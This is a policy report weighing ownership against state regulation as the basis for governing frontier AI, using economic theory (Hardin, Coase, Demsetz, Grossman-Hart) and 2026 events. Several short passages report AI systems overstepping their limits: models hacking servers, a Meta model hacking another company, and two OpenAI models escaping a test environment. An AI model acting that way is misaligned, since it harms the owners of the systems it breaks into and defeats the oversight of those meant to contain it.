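# Who should govern artificial intelligence: owners or the state?

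## Two answers to the question of who should govern AI

AI governance means deciding how people build and use artificial intelligence, and enforcing those decisions. Companies, legislatures, courts and standards bodies all do some of it. Writers who ask who should have the final say mostly choose between the firms that own the resources used to make an AI system and the state. Supporters of ownership want firms to decide within the ordinary law of property and contract, and to pay for the harm their products cause. Supporters of the state want a public authority to set rules that firms must follow whether or not they agree.

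The choice matters most for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The argument over them intensified in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI developer Anthropic drew wide attention and it emerged that AI models had hacked into servers (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026, *Global tug of war over AI rules*). The European Union already had an AI law by then, while American lawmakers were still debating whether to require a "kill switch".

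### What there is to govern

Training uses data and compute to produce a model. The data are the text, images and other records the model learns from. Compute is the chips, data centers and processing time used to train the model and later to run it. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run it.

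A developer can therefore share a model by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers send requests over the internet, by giving copies to a few chosen organizations, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls this choice a governance act in its own right. The choice affects how much control the developer keeps, since it can cut off customers who use the model on its machines but can't recall weights it has published.

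To govern AI is to decide what a developer trains, what it releases and in what form, who may use the result and for what, and when the system is retired. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles from an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, follows an AI system from planning and design through data collection, building, testing and operation to retirement. It notes that the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is running.

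### Goods, harms and rules

Both answers use terms from economics, which sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. Together, these properties define four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
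| **Not rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

The boundaries between the cells are not fixed. A cinema seat becomes rival once the cinema is full. Technology can also change whether a good is excludable. A television broadcast was a public good until encryption let stations shut out viewers who had not paid. The case for ownership needs data, weights and compute all to belong in the private cell, but whether they do is disputed.

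The table helps to explain why market and state came to look like the only two options. Mid-twentieth-century economists assigned private goods, such as bread, to the market because sellers can withhold them from people who don't pay. They left most other goods to government, which can use taxes to fund what no seller could charge for.

Governance by owners works less well when a sale affects people who had no part in it. Economists call such effects, whether harmful or beneficial, externalities. If a firm rents a model to a customer who uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed, but the price of the rental doesn't reflect that harm.

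Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It leaves the decision with the owner, who pays if that decision causes harm, so people who favor ownership can usually accept it. Binding regulation is a set of rules that a public authority can enforce with penalties, whether or not the regulated firm agrees. It takes part of the decision away from the owner, often before anyone has suffered harm.

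A voluntary commitment is a firm's promise that no authority can legally enforce. The most prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment.

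### Hardin's pasture

The best-known argument for pairing the market with the state is ecologist Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. The paper is about human population growth, but it is best remembered for its example about cows.

In a hypothetical example, ten herders share an open pasture, and each is deciding whether to add one more animal. An extra cow would earn its owner $100, but it would also eat grass that the other cows needed, causing a loss of $150 spread over all the herds. The owner would bear a tenth of that loss, $15, and so gain $85, while the ten herders together would lose $50.

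Each of the other herders is also better off adding a cow, whatever the neighbors do, so all ten add one. Each now collects $100 and bears a tenth of the damage from ten cows, which is $150, so each is $50 worse off than if nobody had added a cow. A herder who foresaw this and held back would have done even worse, bearing $135 of damage from the neighbors' cows and earning nothing. As long as the figures hold, each herder has the same reason to add another cow, and they keep adding them until the grass fails.

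Suppose adding a cow brings its owner a benefit *b* and does total damage *c* to the group, shared equally among its *n* herders. A herder gains by adding the cow whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *b* is less than *c*. When *b* is between those two values, each herder acts sensibly by adding a cow, but they all lose when everyone does so. This range widens as *n* grows, because each herder bears a smaller share of the damage.

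Appeals to conscience do not change these gains and losses. One way to change them is to divide the pasture into private plots. An owner who overstocks his own plot bears the full $150 loss, so he will not do it for a $100 gain. The other way is to keep the pasture shared and have an authority cap the number of animals, with a fine large enough to cancel the $85 gain. On Hardin's reasoning these are the only options, and Garrido-Merchán argues that the two standard answers about who should govern AI, owners or the state, inherit exactly this choice.

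Hardin's later account, *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), is more careful than the slogan. It credits the pasture example to William Forster Lloyd, who described it in lectures at Oxford in 1833. Hardin had started from Adam Smith's assumption that separate self-serving decisions add up to the best result for everyone, but adopted Lloyd's view while redrafting. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy and illustrated it with bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but not want everyone else to, so most people support a law that stops everyone. Such coercion rests on consent, which makes it much milder than rule by decree.

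Hardin also admitted that the essay should have said "unmanaged" commons, since its argument applied only where people may help themselves. A managed commons, Hardin wrote, is either socialism or "the privatism of free enterprise", and "Either one may work; either one may fail". So the pasture example rules out leaving a commons unmanaged, but it gives no reason to prefer either owners or the state. Even the corrected version lists only two kinds of management, although by 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations under their own rules.

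The argument also applies to AI only in part, because a frontier developer can control who has access to its data centers and models. But a developer that keeps all the revenue from an early release, and bears only a fraction of any damage, has the same reason to go ahead as a herder has to add another cow to a shared pasture.

### The market frame and the state frame

This report uses Garrido-Merchán's names for the two answers, the market frame and the state frame. In the market frame, data, weights and compute are private goods. Property and contract determine who gets them, and the firms that own them govern them. In the state frame, a central public regulator imposes binding rules, and owners cannot opt out.

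The EU's AI Act is the only one of Garrido-Merchán's three examples of the state frame that fits. It came into force in 2024 and covers the development, deployment, distribution and use of AI systems throughout the bloc. According to Chee and colleagues, its enforcers are the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor, and authorities that the member states designate.

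The other two examples bind nobody. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, wrote one of them, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, over 18 months with help from more than 240 organizations. NIST describes this guide as "intended for voluntary use". The other example is the OECD's AI principles. The OECD can bind its members by issuing a Decision, but it issued the principles as a Recommendation. Recommendations are "not legally binding", though governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best.

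Whether a rule is binding depends on what happens to a firm that refuses to follow it, not on whether a public body wrote it. By that test, the NIST framework and the OECD principles are voluntary, as is the White House accord, even though a president hosted its signing. A firm that follows all three is still operating within the market frame. A private contract, by contrast, is binding because a court will enforce it, even though no public body wrote it.

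### One model, four decisions

Suppose a firm has just trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can use it to find and patch flaws, but attackers can use it to find and exploit the same ones. Someone now has to decide what happens to the model.

The first decision is whether and how to release a model. Under the market frame, the firm's managers decide whether to sell the model and whether to publish its weights or keep them private. They weigh revenue against reputation and the risk of lawsuits, and they answer to the firm's owners. Under the state frame, a regulator sets conditions that must be met before the firm may release the model, such as tests the model must pass. The regulator could also allow only some forms of release, for instance paid access but not publication of the weights.

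Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had trained a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, and would not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page describes a "gated research preview" for selected defenders of important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that general release would have to wait for safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic made the decision to hold back itself, as supporters of the market frame hope companies will.

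Under the market frame, the firm chooses its customers and sets the price, and an organization it turns down can only look for another supplier. Under the state frame, the state sets rules for who is eligible. These rules might reserve the model for licensed security teams, or require the firm to supply a small water utility that it has no commercial reason to serve.

In the real case, the first group had roughly 50 organizations, which by early June had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 more from over 15 countries, which each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. It looked for organizations whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose, but it is a judgment one expects from a civil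 defense ministry, and here a company made it after working with the US government, among others.

The two frames differ more sharply on military use. In the market frame, an army is a customer. The firm writes into the contract what the army may do with the model, and the army can accept, bargain or buy elsewhere. In the state frame, public authorities decide whether the armed forces may use the model to break into an enemy's systems, and the firm's views carry no special weight. The law might forbid sales to foreign armies, or compel the firm to supply its own country's. This is awkward in a way the other decisions are not, because the state that writes the rules is also the buyer.

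Finally, if the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the firm decides under the market frame whether to withdraw it, and customers with a contract for continued service may sue if it does. Under the state frame, an authority can order the withdrawal over the firm's objections. The US government did something similar in 2026, when it used an export control directive to suspend all access to two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the company nor the department could have fully withdrawn the models.

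So within a few months, one company had chosen its own customers for one model and lost control over access to two others. Real arrangements usually mix the two frames, which are best treated as simplified cases that help show which way a given arrangement leans. The market frame depends heavily on the state. A firm can turn a customer away because courts uphold its contracts and the police will pursue anyone who steals its model weights. In that frame, the state enforces the owner's decisions but does not make them. The state frame usually lets firms keep their models and decide prices, staffing and most questions of design.

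Most people who argue about AI combine the two answers. A person might want owners to choose their customers, a regulator to test models before release, and courts to deal with any harm afterwards. Even the White House accord allows for a mixture, since it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start", while Basu reports that the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as all that was needed.

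## The case for letting owners govern

People who defend the market frame rarely set out the whole argument in one place. It comes to four premises:

1. Data, models and compute are private goods.
2. The right to govern a thing belongs to its owner.
3. Owners bear enough of the consequences of their decisions to decide well.
4. Competition, contract and the courts correct the owners who don't.

If all of these hold, a regulator has little to add, because the people who can decide also have good reason to decide well, and something stops them when they don't. The argument fails if any one of these conditions is false. For example, a firm might own its model outright and still be a bad judge of how to use it if most of the damage falls on strangers. This section tests the claim that owning a thing carries a right to govern it, and later sections test whether the inputs to AI are private goods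 and whether owners pay for the harm they cause.

### Why the inputs look like private property

Compute is the easiest part of AI to classify as a private good, because a chip training one model can't train another at the same time, and the owner of a data center can keep others out. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg predicts that compute will stay finite however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one thing will always mean giving up another. Meta plans to offer a free service and to sell extra compute as a private good, through a continuous auction.

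It is harder to exclude others from weights and data, because they are so easy to copy, so owners rely on law and secrecy. ICLE's *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, a brief from a research center sympathetic to markets, describes the legal tools. Copyright protects source code and documentation. Patents protect some algorithms and model designs. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because rivals lack it, such as training data, training settings and the layout of a data center. A developer can license any of this on terms it chooses. If it keeps the weights on its own machines, customers never get a copy, so it doesn't have to rely on a court to exclude them.

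Supporters also argue that the law *should* let developers exclude people. The economist Harold Demsetz argued that some private right over ideas leads people to develop them faster, because an originator gains little from developing an idea that anyone may take freely. A frontier model fits the situation he had in mind, since it is expensive to train and cheap to copy.

Owners disagree about how far this should go. In his essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Yet ICLE notes that the license for Meta's Llama 3 model forbade people to use it to improve competing language models. Meta has wanted to restrict what others can learn from its model while remaining free to learn from theirs, and it is probably not alone in that.

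### Who decides what nobody foresaw

Even if the inputs are private property, it doesn't follow that their owner should have the final say over how people use them. The economics of contracts offers one reason to think the owner should. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, starts from the fact that no contract covers everything that might happen, so somebody has to decide the rest. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as having residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide everything about it that no contract or law has already settled.

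Ownership matters because people invest according to what they expect to keep. Say a developer rents a data center with unusual chips. Rewriting its training software to suit them would cost the developer $6 million and add $10 million to the joint value of the two businesses. The new software would be useless anywhere else, and the rental contract doesn't cover it.

Once the developer has spent the 6, the data center's owner can refuse to run the new software without a share of the gain of 10. If they split it evenly, the developer gets 5 and loses 1 overall. A developer that expects this won't invest, and the two firms together miss out on a net gain of 4. If the developer owns the data center, nobody else can demand a share for running the software. The developer keeps the full 10, comes out 4 ahead, and so invests.

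Giving one party ownership can discourage the other from investing. Suppose the data center's operator also has an improvement in mind, one that costs 7 and adds 12. As owner, the operator would keep the 12 and gain 5. If the developer owns the data center, the operator has to split the 12 and would get only 6 after spending 7, so it doesn't invest. Developer ownership now produces a net gain of 4 and operator ownership a net gain of 5, so the operator should own the data center. In general, control should go to the party whose investment matters most.

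Frontier AI developers often face situations nobody foresaw. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, no contract specified who should get the model first, so the company decided. A defender of owners can add that a firm has more reason to spend money on finding out what its models can do if it expects to keep control over such decisions.

But the sums above count only the value to the two firms. They leave out harm to anyone else, such as a hospital patient who suffers when a customer misuses the model. Residual rights are also, by definition, whatever the law leaves over. If a legislature required a license for frontier models, the owner's residual rights would shrink, and Grossman and Hart's theory wouldn't imply that this was a mistake. The theory gives a good reason to let owners make the decisions the law leaves open, but it doesn't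 show how many a legislature should leave to them.

### Cohen's objection: property is power over people

The American legal philosopher Morris Cohen challenged the premise itself in "Property and Sovereignty" (1927). Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's command over people. Cohen argued that *dominium* gives owners a degree of *imperium*. A property right is a relation between the owner and everyone else, because its core is the power to exclude them, with the state's help if necessary. If you need what I own, I can make you do things as a condition of using it. The owner of land or machinery that other people depend on therefore governs them to some degree, though they never chose that owner. Cohen concluded that a community should justify and limit this power as it would any other power to govern, not that it should abolish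 private property.

This describes frontier AI rather well. When Anthropic chose about 200 organizations to receive Mythos Preview, it also decided that all others would have to look for their flaws without it. Meta wants to give billions of people personal agents, and its rules for those agents would reach more people than most national laws do. Zuckerberg seems to see the problem. Meta concedes in its essay that it would be bad for the world for Zuckerberg "or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker" over how superintelligence is deployed.

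Defenders of ownership reply, first, that customers can leave. A firm has to persuade people to deal with it, whereas a government can conscript them or seize their property. The essay gives this some support, since Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If that's right, a developer's power to refuse a customer may last only until a rival catches up.

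I think a water utility with an unpatched flaw would find two months a long time.

Leaving also helps only customers, so it doesn't protect people harmed by someone else's use of a model.

The second part of the reply is that owners answer to the law. This is true, but it concedes most of Cohen's objection, because it means the public decides how much power owners have. That leaves only a presumption that the owner decides unless there is a good reason to settle the matter publicly. Most supporters of the market frame could accept this, though their case would then depend more on whether owners decide well.

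### How ownership makes people count costs

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", Hardin's herder overstocks a shared pasture because most of the damage falls on other people. The economic case for ownership is that owners bear more of the damage from their own decisions.

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), Demsetz argued that a primary function of property is to internalize externalities, which means making whoever takes a decision account for its effects on others. This has costs, because people have to mark boundaries, catch trespassers and negotiate. His thesis was that new property rights emerge when the gains from internalizing an effect exceed those costs.

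Demsetz took his main example, hunting around Quebec, from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock. In the 1630s the Montagnais people hunted mostly for food and a few furs, and Leacock found no evidence that they owned land privately. Each hunter left less game for others, but the effect was too small to matter. The fur trade then made furs valuable, and people hunted much more. By the early 1700s groups were claiming hunting areas about two leagues square, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to keep others out. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula divided their land into quarters, hunted a different one each year, and kept a central tract in reserve. Similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where animals wandered long distances and had less commercial value. Demsetz admitted that a rigorous test of the thesis would need much more evidence.

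Ownership also gives people a reason to plan for the future. A hunter on open land who spares a beaver leaves it for somebody else, while an owner who spares one can expect to benefit from it next year or to sell the land for more. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to sell next year's model has a reason not to let this year's model ruin its reputation.

Private owners can still harm their neighbors, but Demsetz argued that they can resolve these conflicts more easily than people who own land in common. Suppose a farmer wants an engineer to stop building a dam. If the whole community owns the land, the engineer can promise to stop but can't promise that nobody else will build one, so the farmer has to bargain with everyone. If the engineer owns the site, the farmer only has to reach an agreement with the engineer.

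This works badly when an activity affects many people. In Demsetz's example, homeowners might together be willing to pay a factory to cut its smoke, but organizing them could cost more than it is worth. Misuse of an AI model can also affect many people who would be too expensive to organize.

Demsetz also compared private ownership mainly with land that anyone may use, and chose not to examine state ownership in detail. So his paper makes a good case for having an owner, but a much weaker one against having a regulator. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* adds that Demsetz took for granted the institutions that must exist before property can emerge.

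It's also not obvious who owns a large company. Demsetz thought shareholders were lenders, and that a company's president and perhaps a few other executives had effective control. In practice, then, letting owners govern means letting a few executives govern with other people's money. Limited liability makes it much easier to raise that money, but it also caps the consequences for shareholders, who can lose only what they paid for their shares.

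### Bargaining and what it requires

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) offered a way to deal with harms that fall on people other than the owner. It pointed out that stopping A from harming B also harms A, so the question is which harm to avoid. The best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss from the last steer |
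|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose a third steer would earn the rancher $2 after other costs. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the steer costs $3 in compensation, so the rancher doesn't keep it. If the law doesn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the steer and the rancher will accept anything over $2, so they make a deal and the steer goes. Now suppose the steer would earn $4. The rancher keeps it in both cases, paying the $3 if liable and turning down the farmer's $3 if not. The law affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

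Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources end up in efficient uses whoever holds the rights at the start. For those uses to be the same whoever starts with the rights, two more conditions must hold. Moving money between people must not change the total value they place on the disputed activity, and everyone must have enough money to back their preferences. The second condition often fails. If the law let a developer train on published drawings for free, illustrators might care a great deal about stopping it but lack the money to pay the developer to stop.

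Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, make contact, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When that costs more than the deal is worth, the deal doesn't happen, so it matters a lot who the law first gave the rights to. Readers tended to miss this. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists were drawn to the first four sections of Coase's article, which take up seven and a half of its 44 pages.

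An AI developer can realistically bargain with a newspaper whose archive it wants, or with a cloud company, but not with everyone a future cyberattack might hurt, because nobody knows who those people are. Coase wrote that direct government regulation is one alternative for problems like smoke, which affect very large numbers of people.

Coase's article still gives supporters of ownership an argument. He described government as "a super-firm (but of a very special kind)". An ordinary firm that runs things badly can lose out to a competitor that does the same work for less, while a government can avoid the market altogether. A firm's mistakes are therefore easier to correct, provided the people they harm are the ones choosing between firms.

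### The tools owners have

The simplest way for an owner to govern a model is by contract. Terms of service list what customers may not do, and a developer can stop dealing with anyone who breaks them. But terms alone work only to the extent that the developer notices violations. Providing access through an interface solves much of this problem, because every request runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can keep records, refuse dangerous requests, limit how much anyone uses the model and close an account within minutes.

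A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this and keeps only the license. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said in August that it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta can put any terms it likes in the licenses, but it can't watch what people do with their copies.

Staged release lets an owner learn about a model's risks before releasing it fully. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and looked for signs of misuse as it went. Anthropic applied the same idea to a far more dangerous model, Mythos Preview, by limiting its release.

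Many developers also publish safety policies, which specify the tests a model must pass and what the company will do if the model fails. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Zuckerberg's answer at Meta is to give the independent board of directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving everything to one person. Meta is still, in the essay's words, "a founder-controlled company", so the directors who are supposed to check Zuckerberg depend on his votes for their seats.

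Some owners have tried to bind themselves more tightly through their company's legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with a nonprofit foundation in control. Directors of such a company may turn down profit for the sake of safety, but outsiders have little power to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and shareholders with a majority of the shares can vote to abandon the form.

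Anthropic went further with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their special class of stock lets them elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. This addresses a weakness in the case for owners, because it lets people with nothing to gain from a risky release choose directors who oversee it. Owners can make a commitment like this hard to reverse, but it is difficult for them to make it permanent, since a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

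### The argument in 2026

The policy writer Adam Thierer gave this side of the debate its best-known slogan with the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, and that a policy built around worst cases will prevent many of the best outcomes. The position draws on Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among many people. Thierer accepts precaution where the threatened harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who want to regulate frontier models usually say that these models fall within that exception.

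Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the White House accord of September 2026 as a path toward a self-regulation standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called it "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Zuckerberg makes the most ambitious case, arguing in the August essay that safety comes from a balance of power and that the greatest danger is a single superintelligence controlled by a few people or by no one. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but Zuckerberg expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where wide access would let people harden every system, and notes that the AI company Hugging Face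 recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

The lawyer example is more convincing than the cybersecurity one. In a lawsuit, two sides argue in turn before a judge, whereas an attacker can pick the weakest target and strike before its owner has installed a patch, even if both have the same model. Zuckerberg partly accepts this, since he asks developers to give the government partly trained models so that it can harden critical systems early. He urges humility about biological weapons and says society should adjust its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable when the first one is likely to be small, but much less so when it could be a pandemic.

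The timing of the essay was unfortunate. It came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

In a social media post on September 15, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that developers have a strong reason to align their models, meaning to make them act as intended, because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. Developers also face "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument that day, saying that a company should pause and fix a product it finds unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide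 slowdown*).

The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety without being forced to. The argument about customers is weaker than it looks, because customers want an agent that serves *them*. If alignment means serving the customer, the best-aligned model would help a criminal customer break into a hospital's network. Competition for customers protects users from bad products, but protecting everybody else depends on liability or the developer's own restraint.

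Competition may even discourage restraint. In the post, Zuckerberg predicts that any developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. But the Meta essay says that once AI systems can improve themselves, any developer that doesn't let its system direct substantial compute toward self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". Zuckerberg's solution is for companies to spend most of their compute on serving people, and Meta has promised to do so. A rival that made no such promise could move faster, and market pressure alone gives it no reason to hold back.

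Zuckerberg also doesn't defend every choice an owner might make. He calls it the "most dangerous scenario" when leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if their reasons are responsible. This view is hard to reconcile with a simple right of owners to decide. It also counts against holding back a model such as Mythos Preview, a decision that looks like one of the better examples of an owner governing well.

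Zuckerberg does want some things from the state, including export controls on chips and limits on the physical production of dangerous materials. But Meta opposes a fixed government review that could delay a release, since the essay warns that the United States could lose its lead with even a month's delay. Other large developers have moved away from this position. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies, of which only Meta rejects review before release. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous model, and Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator should license models for deployment. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing center but does not say whether it should be able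 to stop a release.

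## The case for binding rules made by government

Supporters of binding rules argue that the incentives owners respond to come mostly from customers and investors, while a frontier model can also harm other people, sometimes in ways that compensation could not repair. They add that even a careful owner has no mandate to decide for everyone else.

### Harm to people outside the contract

A contract protects the people who sign it. If an attacker uses a rented AI model against a hospital that never dealt with the model's developer, the hospital had no chance to insist on security guarantees or agree on compensation in advance.

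In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, and days later two members of Congress introduced a bill in response, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu. That same week Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, complained of an AI system that had reached "systems it was never supposed to touch", in a statement that appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Congressman Obernolte. Terms of service do not protect the owner of a computer that a model breaks into from a laboratory, because no customer is involved. A rule that covered only released models would also have missed the problem, since these models escaped during testing.

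A binding rule also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. A developer that spends six months on extra safety work risks losing customers to one that doesn't. If a rule makes every developer do the same work, the careful developer no longer faces that risk.

An opponent can reply that models also help people who never paid for them. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and a company patches it, everyone who runs that software is safer. A rule that delayed the model would leave them exposed for longer. This is a good reply, and it means that effects on outsiders could justify speeding up a developer as easily as slowing it down, depending on how large the possible harm is and whether anyone can repair it.

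### Harm that cannot be undone

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill called SB 1047, but he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A small example shows why waiting can be a mistake even when a catastrophe is unlikely.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it brings society a gain of 10 if it is safe and causes a permanent loss of 300 if it is unsafe. The developer could instead spend a year testing, which would reveal whether the model is safe but cut the gain from a safe model to 7.

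| Choice | Model is safe (95%) | Model is unsafe (5%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −300 | −5.5 |
| Test for a year, release only if safe | +7 | 0 | +6.65 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5 on average, while waiting a year is worth 0.95 × 7 = 6.65. Waiting helps only because of what the developer learns during the year. If the developer learned nothing and released the model anyway, the average result would be −8.35, which is worse than releasing at once.

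Waiting can be the better choice even when releasing a model immediately has a positive expected value. If the chance that the model is unsafe were 2%, the expected value would be 3.8 for releasing it now and 6.86 for waiting a year. Releasing now is better only if that chance is below about 1%, because the loss from the delay then exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

This depends on the loss being permanent. If the developer could withdraw the model as soon as harm appeared and keep the loss to 20, releasing now would be worth 8.5, and waiting a year would be a waste. A developer that runs a model on its own machines may be able to do this for some kinds of misuse, but one that has published the weights cannot withdraw them, and no developer can recall a pathogen that somebody has already made with its model's help.

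Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test passes every safe model but also passes one unsafe model in ten. Waiting is then worth 6.65 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 300 = 5.15, still far better than releasing now. If the test also fails one safe model in ten, the figure drops to about 4.5. But if the test misses more than about 44% of unsafe models, the average damage from the ones it passes outweighs the gain, and the best choice is never to release the model, even if the test never fails a safe one.

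A developer that expected to bear the full loss of 300 would wait even without a government rule. But suppose it would collect the whole gain and bear only 40 of the loss, because most victims couldn't prove where the damage came from. Releasing now would then be worth 7.5 to the developer and waiting would be worth 6.65, so it would release the model, and society would lose 5.5 on average. The developer would wait only if it expected to bear more than 57 of the 300. A court could make it pay a larger share afterwards, but only if it still had the money.

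### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If so, every industry using it suffers damage in proportion to how good the technology has become, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it. Some of these industries can't switch back.

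Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people grow more confident that none is as time passes without one. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that it hasn't happened yet, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. Then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The paper's example starts with μ at 20% and assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. With those figures, μ is about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 3% after forty.

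A planner who wanted the most output, net of damage, would switch an industry to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × *L*

where η is the probability that the industry can't switch back and *L* is everything it would lose by being stuck, added up over the future and discounted. If every industry could always switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The reason for delay comes entirely from irreversibility.

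The planner starts with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and leaves the most dangerous until last. In the illustration, each industry has an even chance of being stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

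A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its capability. Its long-run benefits also become so large that delaying them a few years reduces the total only slightly. This result holds only when the possible damage is large. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

Firms adopt too early in this model because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. The government can correct this with a tax equal to the expected damage to everyone else:

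tax = μλη(δ − γ)*Q* / (ρ − *g*)

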